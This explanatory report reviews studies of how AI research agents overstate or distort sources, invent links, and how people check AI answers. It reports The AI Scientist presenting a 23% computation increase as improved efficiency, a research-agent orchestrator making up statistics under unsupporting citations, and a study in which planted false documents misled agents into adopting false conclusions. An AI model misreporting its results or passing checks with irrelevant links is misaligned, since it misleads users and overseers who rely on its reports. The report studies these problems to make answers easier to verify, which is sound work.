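Both changes together cut the rate by more than half, and either one alone did much less. A model has to see a condition before it can report it, and even then it may leave it out. A model may also cite a page it opened but didn't read in full. On the same collection, QUEST visited 74% of the pages it cited but smoothed more than Luna did. A separate model read each page and passed QUEST only the extracts relevant to its search.

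A report with a lower score can also be less useful. One question was about how an AI system can learn new tasks without losing old knowledge. A report written with only web search advised that protection of old knowledge should be "soft and probabilistic, not permanently frozen", which scored 4 because the cited papers also show that freezing works. A report written with the documents and instructions listed frozen and soft methods as options and scored 1. The researchers describe the central takeaway as unchanged, but only the first report recommended a method. The second is more faithful to the sources but gives less help to someone choosing a method, unless it also explains when each option works best.

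SmoothScore has no penalty for this. It measures only overstatement, so a report that hedged every conclusion into vagueness would get an excellent score.

### How well the score matches human judgment

Two of the researchers scored 73 conclusions without knowing which system had written them. They gave the same score to 58% and came within one point on 96%. GPT-5, the judge, matched the first researcher on 56% and came within one point on 93%. By this measure, GPT-5 agrees with a person about as well as another person does, but people evidently find the five-point scale hard to apply consistently.

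Agreement is weaker on the conclusions that GPT-5 flagged by scoring them 3 or more, which are the ones the headline rates count. The first researcher scored only 62% of these that high, and the rest needed at most a caveat by that researcher's standard. The headline rates are therefore probably too high, unless GPT-5 also missed a similar number of conclusions that the researcher would have flagged.

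The judge also widened the gaps between systems. The 73 conclusions came from three of the seven, and these are the average scores that the researcher and three model judges gave them:

| Scored by | GPT-5.6 Luna | DR Tulu | Gemini Deep Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| First researcher | 1.96 | 2.16 | 2.71 |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 | 2.60 | 3.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.33 | 2.96 | 3.83 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.88 | 3.32 | 4.42 |

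The researcher's scores for Luna and Gemini differed by 0.75 points, and GPT-5's differed by 1.33. GPT-5 was more lenient than the researcher toward Luna, which is also an OpenAI model, and stricter toward the other two. That could be favoritism, but it can't explain the ranking, because every judge, including Google's model, put the three systems in the same order, with Google's agent last. The order is much better established than any of the percentages, which would have been far higher with Sonnet 4.5 as the judge.

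A model judge can also make mistakes because its evidence is incomplete. GPT-5 receives only the passages that the two agents extracted, and its rubric requires it to treat them as all the evidence there is. If the skeptic overlooks a qualification, the conclusion gets too high a score. The human check can't reveal this error if the scorers followed the same rubric, as they were meant to.

### When the sources cover only part of the question

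Smoothing starts from sources that address the question, but often they address only part of it. For example, a student might ask an admissions assistant whether their overseas degree qualifies, what English score they need and whether their average grade is high enough, when the assistant's reference material covers only the first two.

Mohammadi (2026), in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, ran a pilot test of this situation in November. He wrote five three-part questions about UK immigration, studying abroad and software, and paired each with six sets of reference material that covered one, two or all three parts. With some of the material, it was easy to draw a wrong inference. For example, a reader could wrongly infer that healthcare is free for a migrant's whole family from material that included the facts that the migrant pays a health surcharge and that family members have the same entitlement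 to public healthcare, but not what that entitlement is.

Two small models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B, answered each of the 30 cases five times. Their instructions called the text "your reference material" but didn't tell them to stay within it. Haiku made an unsupported claim on 71% of the parts the material didn't cover, and Llama on 90%. Both also added an unsupported claim to about a quarter of the parts it did cover.

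Mohammadi counted an added claim as unsupported even if it was true, and he didn't check the answers against the real rules. But a reader can't tell which sentences came from the material and which came from the model's memory, where immigration rules may be out of date.

Mohammadi then added an instruction to answer only from the material and to say when it didn't cover part of the question. Haiku's rate on uncovered parts fell from 71% to zero, and Llama's fell from 90% to 6%. But Llama also began to withhold answers on 7% of the parts that the material did cover. So the high rates reflect these models' default behavior, which an instruction can largely prevent.

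Most of the remaining errors were small and came from leaving out a qualification in the source. According to the material, many job sites prohibit bots, but a model asked whether bots were allowed answered "No". "Most programmes require 6.5" became a statement that the required English score is 6.5. The material gave consent and a contract as examples of a lawful basis for handling someone's data, but the answer was that explicit consent is necessary. Someone who needs only a 6.0 for the course they want might give up on it because of the answer about English scores, and a glance at the source would seem to confirm the 6.5.

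Model judges have difficulty detecting these errors. After the new instruction, Haiku as the judge flagged an added or strengthened claim in 2% of Haiku's answers on covered parts and 8% of Llama's. Claude Sonnet 5.5 flagged 17% and 19% of the same answers. Mohammadi labeled 30 parts by hand and agreed with the Haiku judge on 20 and the Sonnet judge on 22. On rereading, he decided that some of the disagreements were his own mistakes.

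The pilot is small, and one person wrote the cases, the rubric and the labels. Its scoring is also generous on fit, because an answer that skips an uncovered part still gets full marks for that part. The student would then get two sound answers and might not notice that the third was missing.

### When the source itself is wrong

An answer can also match its sources exactly and still be false, as with the seller's page on the herbal extract. SmoothScore would not flag any problems in a report that cited only such pages.

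Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, tested how easily one bad source can mislead AI research agents. For each of 100 research tasks, they chose a false conclusion and had a model write documents supporting it. They added these documents to the search results of two open research agents, each running on three different models. No report adopted the false conclusion without the documents, but 54.7% did when the results included a single document styled as a paper from a prestigious institution. Adding more copies raised that share only slightly.

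With three documents in the results, agents adopted the false conclusion in 61% of reports when the documents looked like papers and in 37.5% when they looked like social media posts. Each of the three underlying models had classified all of these documents as misleading when asked to verify them directly. As with false premises, a model can recognize a problem when asked about it and still write as if it hadn't. Because the researchers planted the documents, the experiment doesn't show how often agents encounter such material on the open web.

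*Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, August 2026), a survey of AI systems that do scientific research, found no benchmark that audits the claim, the citation, the passage in the source and the reliability of the source together. This finding comes from a reading of the literature, so the survey could have missed one. Its main evidence is about systems, not benchmarks. Of 24 working systems, 83% released their code, but only 38% released the random seeds or execution traces that would help an outsider retrace a run. One person did most of the labeling, and a second, working from abstracts, agreed on 65% of the labels in a sample.

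The closest one may be *Verified Misguidance*, published three months earlier. It checked 761,495 citations from ten models for whether the answer reflected the source and whether the source suited the topic. The answer distorted the source in 30.6% of cases, and 27.1% of citations pointed to an unsuitable kind of source, such as a personal blog cited on a medical question. A third test checked whether the page's purpose, such as selling something, matched the purpose of the question. Based on the published figures, only about 47% of citations passed all three tests.

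A model could do well on one of the two main problems and badly on the other. GPT-5 distorted the source in 42.3% of its citations but chose an unsuitable source in only 8%, while Claude Haiku distorted 12.3% and chose unsuitable sources for 30.1%. Testing for only one problem would have made one of these models look far better than the other.

But a source the study counts as suitable may not be reliable, because the study looks up suitability in a table of topics and types of publication. An outdated government page therefore passes, and a careful blog by a specialist can fail. *SourceBench* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) rates the pages themselves on eight qualities, including accuracy, freshness and the author's accountability, but doesn't check whether they support the answer.

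A newer benchmark adds a test of whether sources are independent. Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, examined 256 answers from Tencent's search assistant that had already passed a correctness check. Of these, 33.2% cited several links that all traced back to one origin, such as copies of the same report. A reader may take three such links for three confirmations. The benchmark also tests whether sources support the answer and how the answer handles conflicts between them, but it weighs the authority of sources only when they disagree. If every source repeats the same mistake, the answer can still get the top score.

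All these tests start from pages that the agent found, and those pages may be one-sided. In *Search Shapes Conclusions* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), two models searched the studies behind 200 medical review questions, reading one study in each of four rounds. Only the order in which the search listed the studies varied. Listing supporting studies first instead of opposing ones shifted the average direction of the evidence the models read by 0.24, on a scale from −1 to 1. The order would presumably have less effect on an agent that reads forty studies instead of four. A report based on a one-sided selection can quote every source correctly and include all their caveats. A reader would have to run a new search to find the missing studies, because none of the report's links lead to them.

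## Making answers easier to check

A person who has to repeat an agent's research to check its report has gained little from the report. Links, quotations and automatic checks are useful if they make checking the answer take far less time, effort and knowledge than finding it unaided.

*From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar standard. An agent meets it if independent reviewers can verify its claims with much less effort than it took to generate them, using only the output, the cited sources and a structured record connecting the two. Taken literally, this is an odd target, because an agent can write a report in minutes and no careful reader could check it in much less. The paper's main example more sensibly compares the effort of checking with the effort a person would need to do the research. Outside evaluators of The AI Scientist, an automated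 research system, spent hours reading code and logs to find out what it had tested, about as much work as doing the research themselves.

Suppose a report makes 40 claims, each with a link, and a reader needs three minutes to open a page, find the passage and compare it with the claim. Checking all 40 would take two hours. If the report displayed the right passage next to each claim and the comparison took 20 seconds, checking them all would take about 13 minutes. Few readers need to check all 40, but at 20 seconds each they have time to check every claim their decision depends on.

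### Links to whole pages

When an answer links to a whole page, the reader has to find the relevant passage, understand it and judge whether it supports the claim. That takes seconds with a drug label, but it could take half an hour with a 200-page report. A reader who doesn't find the passage can't be sure it isn't there.

Some links don't lead to any page. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, April 2026) separates addresses that a model invented from those of real pages that have gone offline. A program requests each address. If it gets an error or no response, it looks for a saved copy in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages. A copy from any date means that the page once existed. Without one, the program counts the address as invented. It makes an exception for one error code that websites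 often send to automated visitors, because those pages usually exist.

The researchers applied this test to about 23,000 links from ten systems, using answers that Du and colleagues had collected for DeepResearch Bench. Between 3% and 13% of each system's links were apparently invented. These are five of the ten:

| System | Links tested | Offline, but once existed | Apparently invented |
|---|---|---|---|
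| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 4.8% | 3.0% |
| OpenAI deep research | 4,121 | 6.6% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 1.1% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4o with search | 387 | 0.0% | 8.8% |
| Gemini deep research | 11,309 | 5.2% | 13.3% |

Gemini's deep research agent gave an average of about 113 links per report, of which about 15 were invented. OpenAI's gave 41, of which one or two were invented. Rao and colleagues conclude that deep research agents invent links more often than models with ordinary search, but they tested only two deep research agents, and OpenAI's had a lower rate of invented links than the average for ordinary search.

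None of GPT-4o's broken links had an archived copy. A system that copies addresses from search results should occasionally pick up a page that has since disappeared, so this suggests that GPT-4o was writing some addresses from memory.

Rao and colleagues call their rates lower bounds, which is too confident. The Wayback Machine doesn't save every page, so a real page that disappeared without a saved copy would count as invented. Other errors lower the rates, such as when a website returns an ordinary page for any address. The systems tested also date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

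Software can fix many broken links before the reader sees the answer. In one study, researchers gave three models a link checker to use while answering 435 questions written by experts. The models could test their own links, replace the ones that failed and test again. The share of broken links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

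The "under 1%" figure makes the results look slightly better than they are. Of all the links GPT-5.1 proposed, 1.8% still looked invented. The checker also couldn't classify 10% to 20% of each model's links, mostly because of paywalls and blocks on automated visitors. When the researchers used a real browser to open 600 unclassified links from an earlier run, 11% were dead. At that rate, another 1% to 2% of all links would be dead but undetected.

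A weaker model, GPT-5 nano, used the checker but kept proposing addresses that had already failed, and 7.5% of its final links were broken. Even when the process works, it shows only that a page exists. Rao and colleagues didn't test whether the replacement pages supported the claims, and a model told to supply a working link could pass the check with an irrelevant one.

### Quoted passages

Putting a quotation next to the claim saves the reader from searching the source for it. The reader still has to understand the passage and judge whether it supports the claim, so a quotation containing the word "renal" doesn't help a patient who doesn't know what the word means.

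Anthropic's Citations API, a service for developers, can identify a cited passage in a plain-text document by the positions of its first and last characters. An application can then highlight the passage there. Because software copies the quotation from the document, the model can't misquote it, though it can still cite the wrong passage.

Even an exact quotation can mislead if the words around it change its meaning. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) had a model judge whether each excerpt that two research systems had copied from web pages was, on its own, supported by the full page. About 4% of one system's excerpts and 6% of the other's failed. This test would pass an excerpt that gives the six-tablet limit on ibuprofen without the kidney warning, because the label does set that limit. Highlighting the sentence on the full label would help more than quoting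 it alone, since the warning would be on the same page.

### Citing while writing or afterwards

A model can attach a citation as it writes a sentence, or a separate step can look for a source once the text is finished. In the second case, the source may support the sentence even though the claim didn't come from it. For example, an assistant might write that the ibuprofen limit is 1,200 mg based on its training, then find a label that gives the same figure.

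This citation is as good as any other for someone who only wants to confirm the limit, but it doesn't show how the assistant reached the answer. A search for support tends to find a page that agrees and may skip one that disagrees. If the sentence is wrong, the cited page won't help anyone trace the mistake, because it came from somewhere else.

Even a model that cites while writing can have a page in its context window, write from memory and then cite the page because it matches. Rao and colleagues describe work by Wallat and colleagues (2024), who found that up to 57% of citations in answers written with retrieved documents were of this kind. Most tests of whether a page supports a sentence can't detect these citations, because they only compare the two.

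Rao and colleagues also report a direct comparison by Saxena and colleagues (2025), in which human raters found errors in 41% of citations made during writing and 37% of those added afterwards. Whether the system had retrieved relevant documents mattered more than when it added the citations. Timing therefore seems to make little difference to how often readers will find a bad citation, though it does affect what they can learn from a good one about where the answer came from.

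### A system that checks its own claims

Software can also first judge whether sources support an answer, and the reader can then review that judgment. *VerifAI* (Košprdić, Ljajić and colleagues, April 2026) describes an open-source search engine for biomedical questions that does this in three steps.

One system searches about 25.5 million abstracts from PubMed, a database of medical research, and selects ten. A small language model then uses them to write an answer, with a PubMed number after each claim. Across 908 test answers, the model made up only three PubMed numbers. It could copy the numbers from the ten selected abstracts, which is much easier than producing a web address from memory.

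Finally, a separate model compares each claim with the abstract it cites and labels the abstract as supporting the claim, contradicting it or providing no evidence either way. The display shows supported sentences in green and contradicted ones in red, with other colors for partial support and missing citations. When readers move the pointer over a sentence, they see the label, the cited abstract and the sentence in that abstract closest in meaning to the claim. If the label looks wrong, they can overrule it there.

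How much time this saves depends on how often the labels are right:

| Test | All labels correct | "Supports" labels correct | "Contradicts" labels correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 122 scientific claims similar to its training data | 89% | 90% | 88% |
| Health claims from another collection | 52% | 67% | 69% |
| The complete system, on 178 questions | 81–84% | 77–90% | 8–19% |

On the first test, the checker did better than GPT-4, which got 81% right. The VerifAI paper's abstract reports that the checker also beat GPT-4 on the second test, HealthVer, but the results don't include GPT-4's score there. On those less familiar claims, the checker chose "no evidence" far too often and recognized only 29% of the supported claims. Such mistakes mostly waste the reader's time by sending them to check a sound claim. A false green label is worse, and about a third of the green labels on HealthVer were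 wrong.

The last row needs more caution because the labels treated as correct came from GPT-4 and GPT-4o, not from people. Both models had mislabeled about a fifth of the claims in the first test. Judged against their labels, most of the checker's red labels were false alarms, and it missed more than half of the contradictions. Contradictions were presumably rare in these answers, which makes false alarms a larger share of the red labels. A red label is a good reason to look at the abstract but not enough to reject the claim.

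One of the checker's mistakes shows why contradictions are hard to detect. The claim was that the most common side effects of semaglutide, a diabetes and weight-loss drug, affect the heart and blood vessels, but according to the abstract, they affect the digestive system. The checker labeled this "no evidence", probably because the abstract contained no explicit denial of the claim.

A fully green answer can still be wrong. GPT-4 Turbo judged that VerifAI's answers reached the same conclusion as an expert's answer in 71% of cases when VerifAI found its own abstracts, and in 81% when experts had selected the abstracts. The checker can't detect that difference because it compares claims only with the abstracts the system found. Košprdić and colleagues also did not test whether the display helps people check answers faster or more accurately.

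### Finding where a mistake began

VerifAI can flag an unsupported sentence but can't show how it got into the answer. In a deep research system, one agent may search and summarize pages, another may combine the summaries into notes, and an orchestrator may assemble the final report. A fact or its citation can be lost whenever one agent passes its work to the next.

In August, Hirsch and colleagues published a method for finding the agent responsible when citations don't fully support a sentence in the report. The method compares the sentence with the material that the last agent received. If that agent made a mistake, the search stops. Otherwise, the method repeats the comparison for the agent that supplied the material.

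The method sorts mistakes into four types. An agent may write something its material doesn't support, which the researchers call a hallucination. It may use a fact that arrived without a citation, drop a citation that did arrive, or keep only some of the citations the sentence needs. They applied the method to three open-source systems on 20 research questions:

| System | Citation recall | Errors traced to the orchestrator | Errors that were hallucinations |
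|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia AI-Q | 58.7% | 84.7% | 31% |
| MS-Agent | 28.5% | 52.6% | 11% |
| TrajectoryKit | 7.1% | 100% | 95% |

Most errors in the first two systems were missing or incomplete citations. The agent had received the supporting information, so a reader looking for it would be repeating work the system had already done. The problem with TrajectoryKit, which ran on a much smaller model, was more serious. Its orchestrator often made up a precise statistic and cited a source that didn't contain it.

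The orchestrator's share of the blame is partly due to the method. The search works backward and stops at the first mistake, so it misses any that earlier agents made. An orchestrator that uses an uncited fact is blamed even if an earlier agent lost the citation. In AI-Q, the agent that wrote the notes made mistakes in 71% of its sampled sentences, compared with 31% for the orchestrator.

Hirsch and colleagues then tried two fixes on AI-Q. One gave the orchestrator excerpts from the sources instead of the notes, and the other told it not to use information without a citation. Each raised citation recall from about 65% to 70% without lowering the quality of the reports. With 50 questions and standard errors of three to four points, a gain of that size could be due to chance. Citation precision rose from 88% to 94% with the excerpts and to 91% with the instruction.

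The diagnosis is also imperfect. On 50 sentences that people had labeled with a type of mistake or as having none, the method gave the same label 76% of the time. That is good enough to suggest which agent a developer should work on first, but not to establish what went wrong in a particular sentence.

### A proposed audit trail

Hirsch and colleagues reconstruct a sentence's history after the report is finished. In February, Rasheed and colleagues proposed that agents record this history as they work and give the record to the reader. The record would be a network linking sources to reasoning steps and reasoning steps to claims. Each link would have a label, such as "supports" or "contradicts", and supporting links would also have a strength from 0 to 1.

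In one test, The AI Scientist was asked to reduce the computation needed to train a model without losing accuracy. Its method improved accuracy but needed 23% more computation, and its report still presented this as better efficiency. In the proposed record, the computation measurement would have a "contradicts" connection to the efficiency claim, so a reader could find the conflict without going through the code. SmoothScore also checks for such conflicts, but only in the cited documents and only after the report is written.

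Rasheed and colleagues define four measures for such a record:

| Measure | What it captures |
|---|---|
| Provenance coverage | Share of claims that a reader can trace all the way back to sources |
| Provenance soundness | Share of citations whose source supports the claim strongly enough |
| Contradiction transparency | Share of the conflicts between sources that the system reports |
| Audit effort | Average number of minutes an expert needs to verify a claim |

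The second is close to citation precision. Audit effort is the only one that directly measures how much work checking takes, and it requires timing real people. The researchers suggest counting the steps and sources behind a claim as an easier substitute. That count could be a very poor estimate of the work, since a single source may be a drug label or a 400-page report.

All of this is still a proposal. The paper promises a demonstration in its introduction but reports no working system and no test with readers, and the perfect scores in its main example are illustrative. The proposal also doesn't resolve a problem with citations added afterwards. A model that writes its own record can give a plausible route to a conclusion it reached another way, or label the cost measurement as support. Such a detailed record could make a bad conclusion look better documented than it is.

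### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics, readers come closest to not having to check an answer at all. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Computers usually do the checking. The most popular program for this among mathematicians is Lean, in which a person or an AI writes both the theorem and its proof as code.

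Writing such proofs used to be very slow. Hales estimates that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which is about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. In September, Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that AI had written in 11 days. The proof is 13 million lines long, too long for anyone to read in full, but people can know it is valid without reading it.

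Someone still has to read the statement of the theorem, because Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the statement in the code, but not that this is the statement people care about. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, illustrates this with a two-line attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ* when *n* is 3 or more. The code uses Lean's natural numbers instead, which include zero. This makes the statement false, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, but Lean still accepts it as well-formed.

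That slip would be noticed, because Lean should reject any proof of a false statement. A slip that makes the statement easier to prove is more dangerous. If the code required *n* to be both at least 3 and less than 3, no number would meet both conditions, and Lean would accept a very short proof of a statement that covers no cases.

A correct proof can also answer a different question from the one in the paper. In October, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. Xena reports that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code doesn't state the paper's main result. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper, so the code doesn't confirm the full result. OpenAI never said that the code covered every main result, but a reader who saw only "checked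 in Lean" could easily assume it did.

An expert can quickly compare a two-line statement with the question. This is much harder for the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetry groups. The company Axiom Math has produced a formal proof, but understanding its statement means reading about 5,600 lines of definitions. According to the Xena post, its author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups on the list. The best evidence that these definitions are right is that the proof works, since leaving out a real group would make the theorem false. An error that made the list too broad would be harder to catch this way, because it would make the theorem easier to prove.

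Running the check can take a lot of computing power too. When the same author tried to check Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory, and Anthropic had to lend him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Lean can also have bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows version 4.33.1 marking a tiny, bogus proof of the theorem as checked. The developers have since fixed that bug for everyone who uses the new version, but a person still has to compare the statement with the question for each new theorem.

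## Whether people open the sources

A link helps someone check an answer only if they open it, and on Google hardly anyone does. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) followed 900 American adults who had agreed to install tracking software on their devices. In March 2025, the participants visited Google search pages 91,121 times. About 18% of their searches produced an AI Overview, the AI-written summary that Google puts above many search results.

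### Clicks on Google's summaries

The software recorded the address and time of each page visit. In April, the researchers, who work at the Pew Research Center, loaded the same search pages again to see which ones had an Overview and which sources it cited. They then looked at what each person had done next:

| Next step | Pages with an Overview | Pages without one |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked a source cited in the Overview | 1% | – |
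| Clicked an ordinary search result | 8% | 15% |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |

In the remaining visits, people searched again or went to another site. "Ended the session" means only that the person left the browser for at least five seconds, so it includes people who switched briefly to another app.

The 1% is approximate because Chapekis and colleagues counted clicks on only the first three sources in each Overview, and some Overviews list more behind a button. Some pages may also have gained or lost an Overview between March and April. Even if the true figure were two or three times as high, nearly all visits would still end without a click on a cited source.

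The gap between 8% and 15% is harder to interpret, because Overviews don't appear at random. They are more common on queries that are long, start with a question word, or contain both a noun and a verb. People who type such queries might click less even without an Overview. The researchers therefore fitted a regression that controlled for these three features and each person's general tendency to click. The odds of clicking a result were still about half as high when an Overview was present.

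That halving applies to short keyword searches. The regression lets the gap vary with the type of query, and its coefficients imply odds only about a fifth lower for a ten-word question with a noun and a verb, assuming the regression uses a plain word count. Overviews appear most often on queries like this, so the raw percentages may exaggerate the difference overviews make.

None of this estimates the causal effect of Overviews on clicking, as Chapekis and colleagues acknowledge. If Google tends to show Overviews for questions that a short text can settle, people would click less on those pages even without the Overview. For example, "What time is it in Tokyo" and "what is it like in Tokyo" are similar in length, but the first needs one fact and the second could lead to an hour of reading.

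An experiment can separate the two explanations. Saharsh Agarwal and Ananya Sen recruited over 1,000 people in early 2026 and gave them a browser extension that removed Overviews for a randomly chosen group. They report in ProMarket that an Overview cut clicks on ordinary results by 39.8% and raised the number of searches without any click by 34.5%. So Overviews cause people to open fewer pages. People who had Overviews didn't report being more satisfied, according to *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026).

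Neither study recorded why people clicked. Some may have opened a cited page to buy something or to read more, so people probably checked a claim in fewer than 1% of visits.

### When it makes sense not to click

It is often reasonable not to open a source. Suppose it takes a minute to open a cited page and find the relevant passage, and one answer in twenty is wrong. If checking caught every error, it would be worthwhile only when a mistake would waste more than 20 minutes of the person's time. If checking caught only half of the errors, the mistake would have to waste more than 40 minutes. Someone looking up a film's release date would rarely lose that much time to a wrong answer.

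The person with kidney disease who asks about ibuprofen has far more to lose, and if they open the brand's label to check the dose, they might also see the kidney warning.

Chapekis and colleagues don't break down their findings by how much was at stake, so the average could include people who check medical answers carefully but ignore the links on everything else. People can also check an answer without clicking, by comparing it with the search results below it or with what they already know.

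Low click rates matter more for AI answers than for published articles. A reader who finds a mistake in an encyclopedia can have it corrected for everyone, but a chatbot's answer usually goes unchecked unless the one person it was written for checks it.

### References in chat assistants

In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 undergraduates to put questions to nine assistants, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, and judge whether the answers were accurate. One question was why leaves change color in the fall. Having to judge accuracy might have led the students to check more than people usually do, but the instructions didn't mention references, so they decided for themselves whether to use them.

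The rates of hovering over and clicking references stayed below 25% for every assistant. ChatGPT had the highest, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. Yet the students' average satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5, even for assistants whose references the researchers had rated as poor. Ouyang and Narechania suggest that people relied on whether an answer sounded plausible.

The rates are hard to interpret because the paper's account of the study doesn't specify whether they are per answer or per reference. ChatGPT averaged 9.5 references per answer. If the students clicked 12% of those, they opened about one source per answer on average, which would be fairly diligent. If they clicked a reference in 12% of answers, they accepted or rejected most answers without opening any sources.

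Twelve students are also too few to establish differences between nine products, and the products date from July 2025. High satisfaction doesn't necessarily mean misplaced trust, since a student who remembers from school why leaves change color can judge an answer to that question without a source.

### Some people always check and others never do

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, used harder questions and made half of the chatbot's answers wrong. Each of their 199 participants answered six multiple-choice questions with the chatbot's answer already on the screen. One question asked which single man-eating animal had killed the most people. The right answer was the Champawat tigress. The chatbot's wrong answer was the Anopheles mosquito, which kills people by transmitting disease rather than by eating them.

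Participants could send the chatbot more messages, press a button that searched Google, or use any other website or AI tool. A browser extension recorded the addresses they visited while they worked on the questions. Earlier research had often asked people whether they had looked anything up, so its results depended on their memory and honesty.

Most people did the same thing on all six questions. Of these, 82 opened at least one ordinary website (one that wasn't an AI tool or AI summary) for every question, and 63 never opened one. Another 54 people opened one for some questions but not others.

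The researchers used a statistical model to separate differences between people from differences between questions. After the model accounted for measured factors such as trust in chatbots, differences between people made up about 90% of the remaining variation in whether someone opened an ordinary website, and differences between questions made up essentially none. The researchers found no sign that people checked wrong answers more often than right ones, or that a chatbot with a warm, enthusiastic style made them check less.

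People were somewhat more likely to open an ordinary website when they believed the question was difficult for the chatbot. But while 115 of the 199 said in their written comments that they checked only under certain conditions, only 54 people's visits to ordinary websites varied between questions. Some of those whose visits didn't vary may have applied a condition that all six questions met, such as not knowing the answer.

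The experiment may also make checking look more like a fixed habit than it is. All six questions were obscure trivia, and a wrong answer cost the participant at most a small bonus. The same person might check an answer about a drug dose but not one about a tigress, and a study with only low-stakes questions couldn't detect that difference.

Yazan and colleagues conclude that people's prior trust in chatbots drives their decision to check. Those who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to open ordinary websites. But the researchers measured trust after the six questions. Someone who checked everything and caught the chatbot in three errors might well report less trust as a result, so part of the link could come from checking affecting trust.

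### They searched instead of following the links

The chatbot linked to its sources, and the researchers had made sure that the links in the prepared answers worked, but participants rarely used them. About 1% of the ordinary pages they visited came from the chatbot's links. Based on the average number of visits, that is roughly 20 pages across 1,194 answers.

Even people who checked an answer rarely opened its citations. The search button next to the chatbot encouraged them to search instead, and many said they looked for agreement between several sources. Comparing sources can be a better test than opening the cited page, which may contain the same mistake as the answer.

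Participants in this study probably checked far more than people normally do. They knew that the researchers were tracking the sites they visited, and they had a search button in front of them. Most people who started the survey quit when they learned they had to install the extension, so those who remained may have been unusual in other ways too.

### Why the comparison with another AI is only a correlation

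People who consulted other AI tools, such as a second chatbot or Google's summaries, were more likely to choose the right answer. Visiting more ordinary websites made no detectable difference. Participants chose their own tools, so this correlation doesn't show that a second chatbot is a better check than a web search.

Yazan and colleagues separated how much each person used other AI tools on average from whether they used them more than usual on a particular question. People who used the tools more on average were more accurate, but the same person was no more accurate on the questions where they used them more. This suggests that the heavier users differed in some other way, perhaps in skill or effort.

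That doesn't rule out a benefit. If people turn to a second AI mainly when a question is hard for them, their lower accuracy on those questions could cancel out any help they get. The same problem affects the result for web search.

The data don't clearly show that a second AI helped people catch errors. People who used other AI tools more were significantly more likely to answer correctly when the chatbot was right, but the association was much smaller and not statistically significant when the chatbot was wrong. At best, the data suggest that a second AI stopped some people from rejecting a correct answer. Yazan and colleagues go beyond this evidence when they recommend other AI tools as an efficient way to combat reliance on chatbots.

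The questions were also unusually hard to answer by web search, because the researchers had chosen ones on which sources conflicted. One was which South American country has the most plant diversity after Brazil. The answer marked as correct was Colombia. The chatbot's answer was Venezuela, and a participant who checked Wikipedia's article on highly diverse countries would have found Venezuela ranked ahead of Colombia. Web search would probably look more useful for ordinary questions on which good sources agree.

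### What unopened links do to trust

Links can change how much people trust an answer even if they never open them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people each asked a chatbot ten questions and rated their trust in every reply from 1 to 10. GPT-4 wrote the replies, which were at most three sentences long. The researchers randomly assigned each person to see zero, one or five citations. Some of those who saw citations got the top Google results for the reply, while the others got unrelated links from earlier participants' questions.

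Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five citations was not statistically significant.

According to the paper's abstract, citations raised trust even when they were random, but the evidence for this is weak. In the main regression, a relevant citation raised trust by 0.39 points. A random one raised it by 0.27 points less, and the remaining gain of about 0.13 points could be due to chance. The analysis also treats ten ratings from one person as if they came from ten people, which makes all the results look more certain than they are. The study provides better evidence that relevant citations raise trust than that random ones do.

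Participants checked citations in 193 of the 1,976 replies that had them (9.8%), although 83 of the 197 people who saw citations checked at least once. The researchers counted it as checking when someone moved the mouse over a citation, which displayed the page's address. People who checked gave lower ratings, which the researchers describe in the abstract as a decrease in trust when participants checked.

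That wording suggests that checking lowered people's trust, but they could equally have looked at the address because they already doubted the reply. The second explanation is closer to the theory Ding and colleagues set out to test, in which trusting someone means not monitoring them. Their other results give little sign that checking lowered trust, since people who had looked at a random citation didn't trust the chatbot significantly less on later questions.

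*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) reports a much larger experiment, run in March and April 2024 with 4,927 American adults. Everyone read answers to the same nine questions, on topics such as gun control, inflation and how often adults need vaccines. The text came from Google's AI summaries, and the researchers varied what appeared around it. One group of 814 people saw the answers without references, and another of 785 saw them with clickable references.

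Participants rated each answer on five qualities, including accuracy and completeness, and the average served as a trust score from 1 to 7. References raised this score by 0.09 points and people's willingness to share the answer with a friend by 0.12 points on a similar scale. Both effects are tiny, and the increase in trust is less than a tenth of the usual spread in the scores. In a stricter test that repeatedly reshuffled people between the groups, a difference in trust this large arose by chance about 3% of the time.

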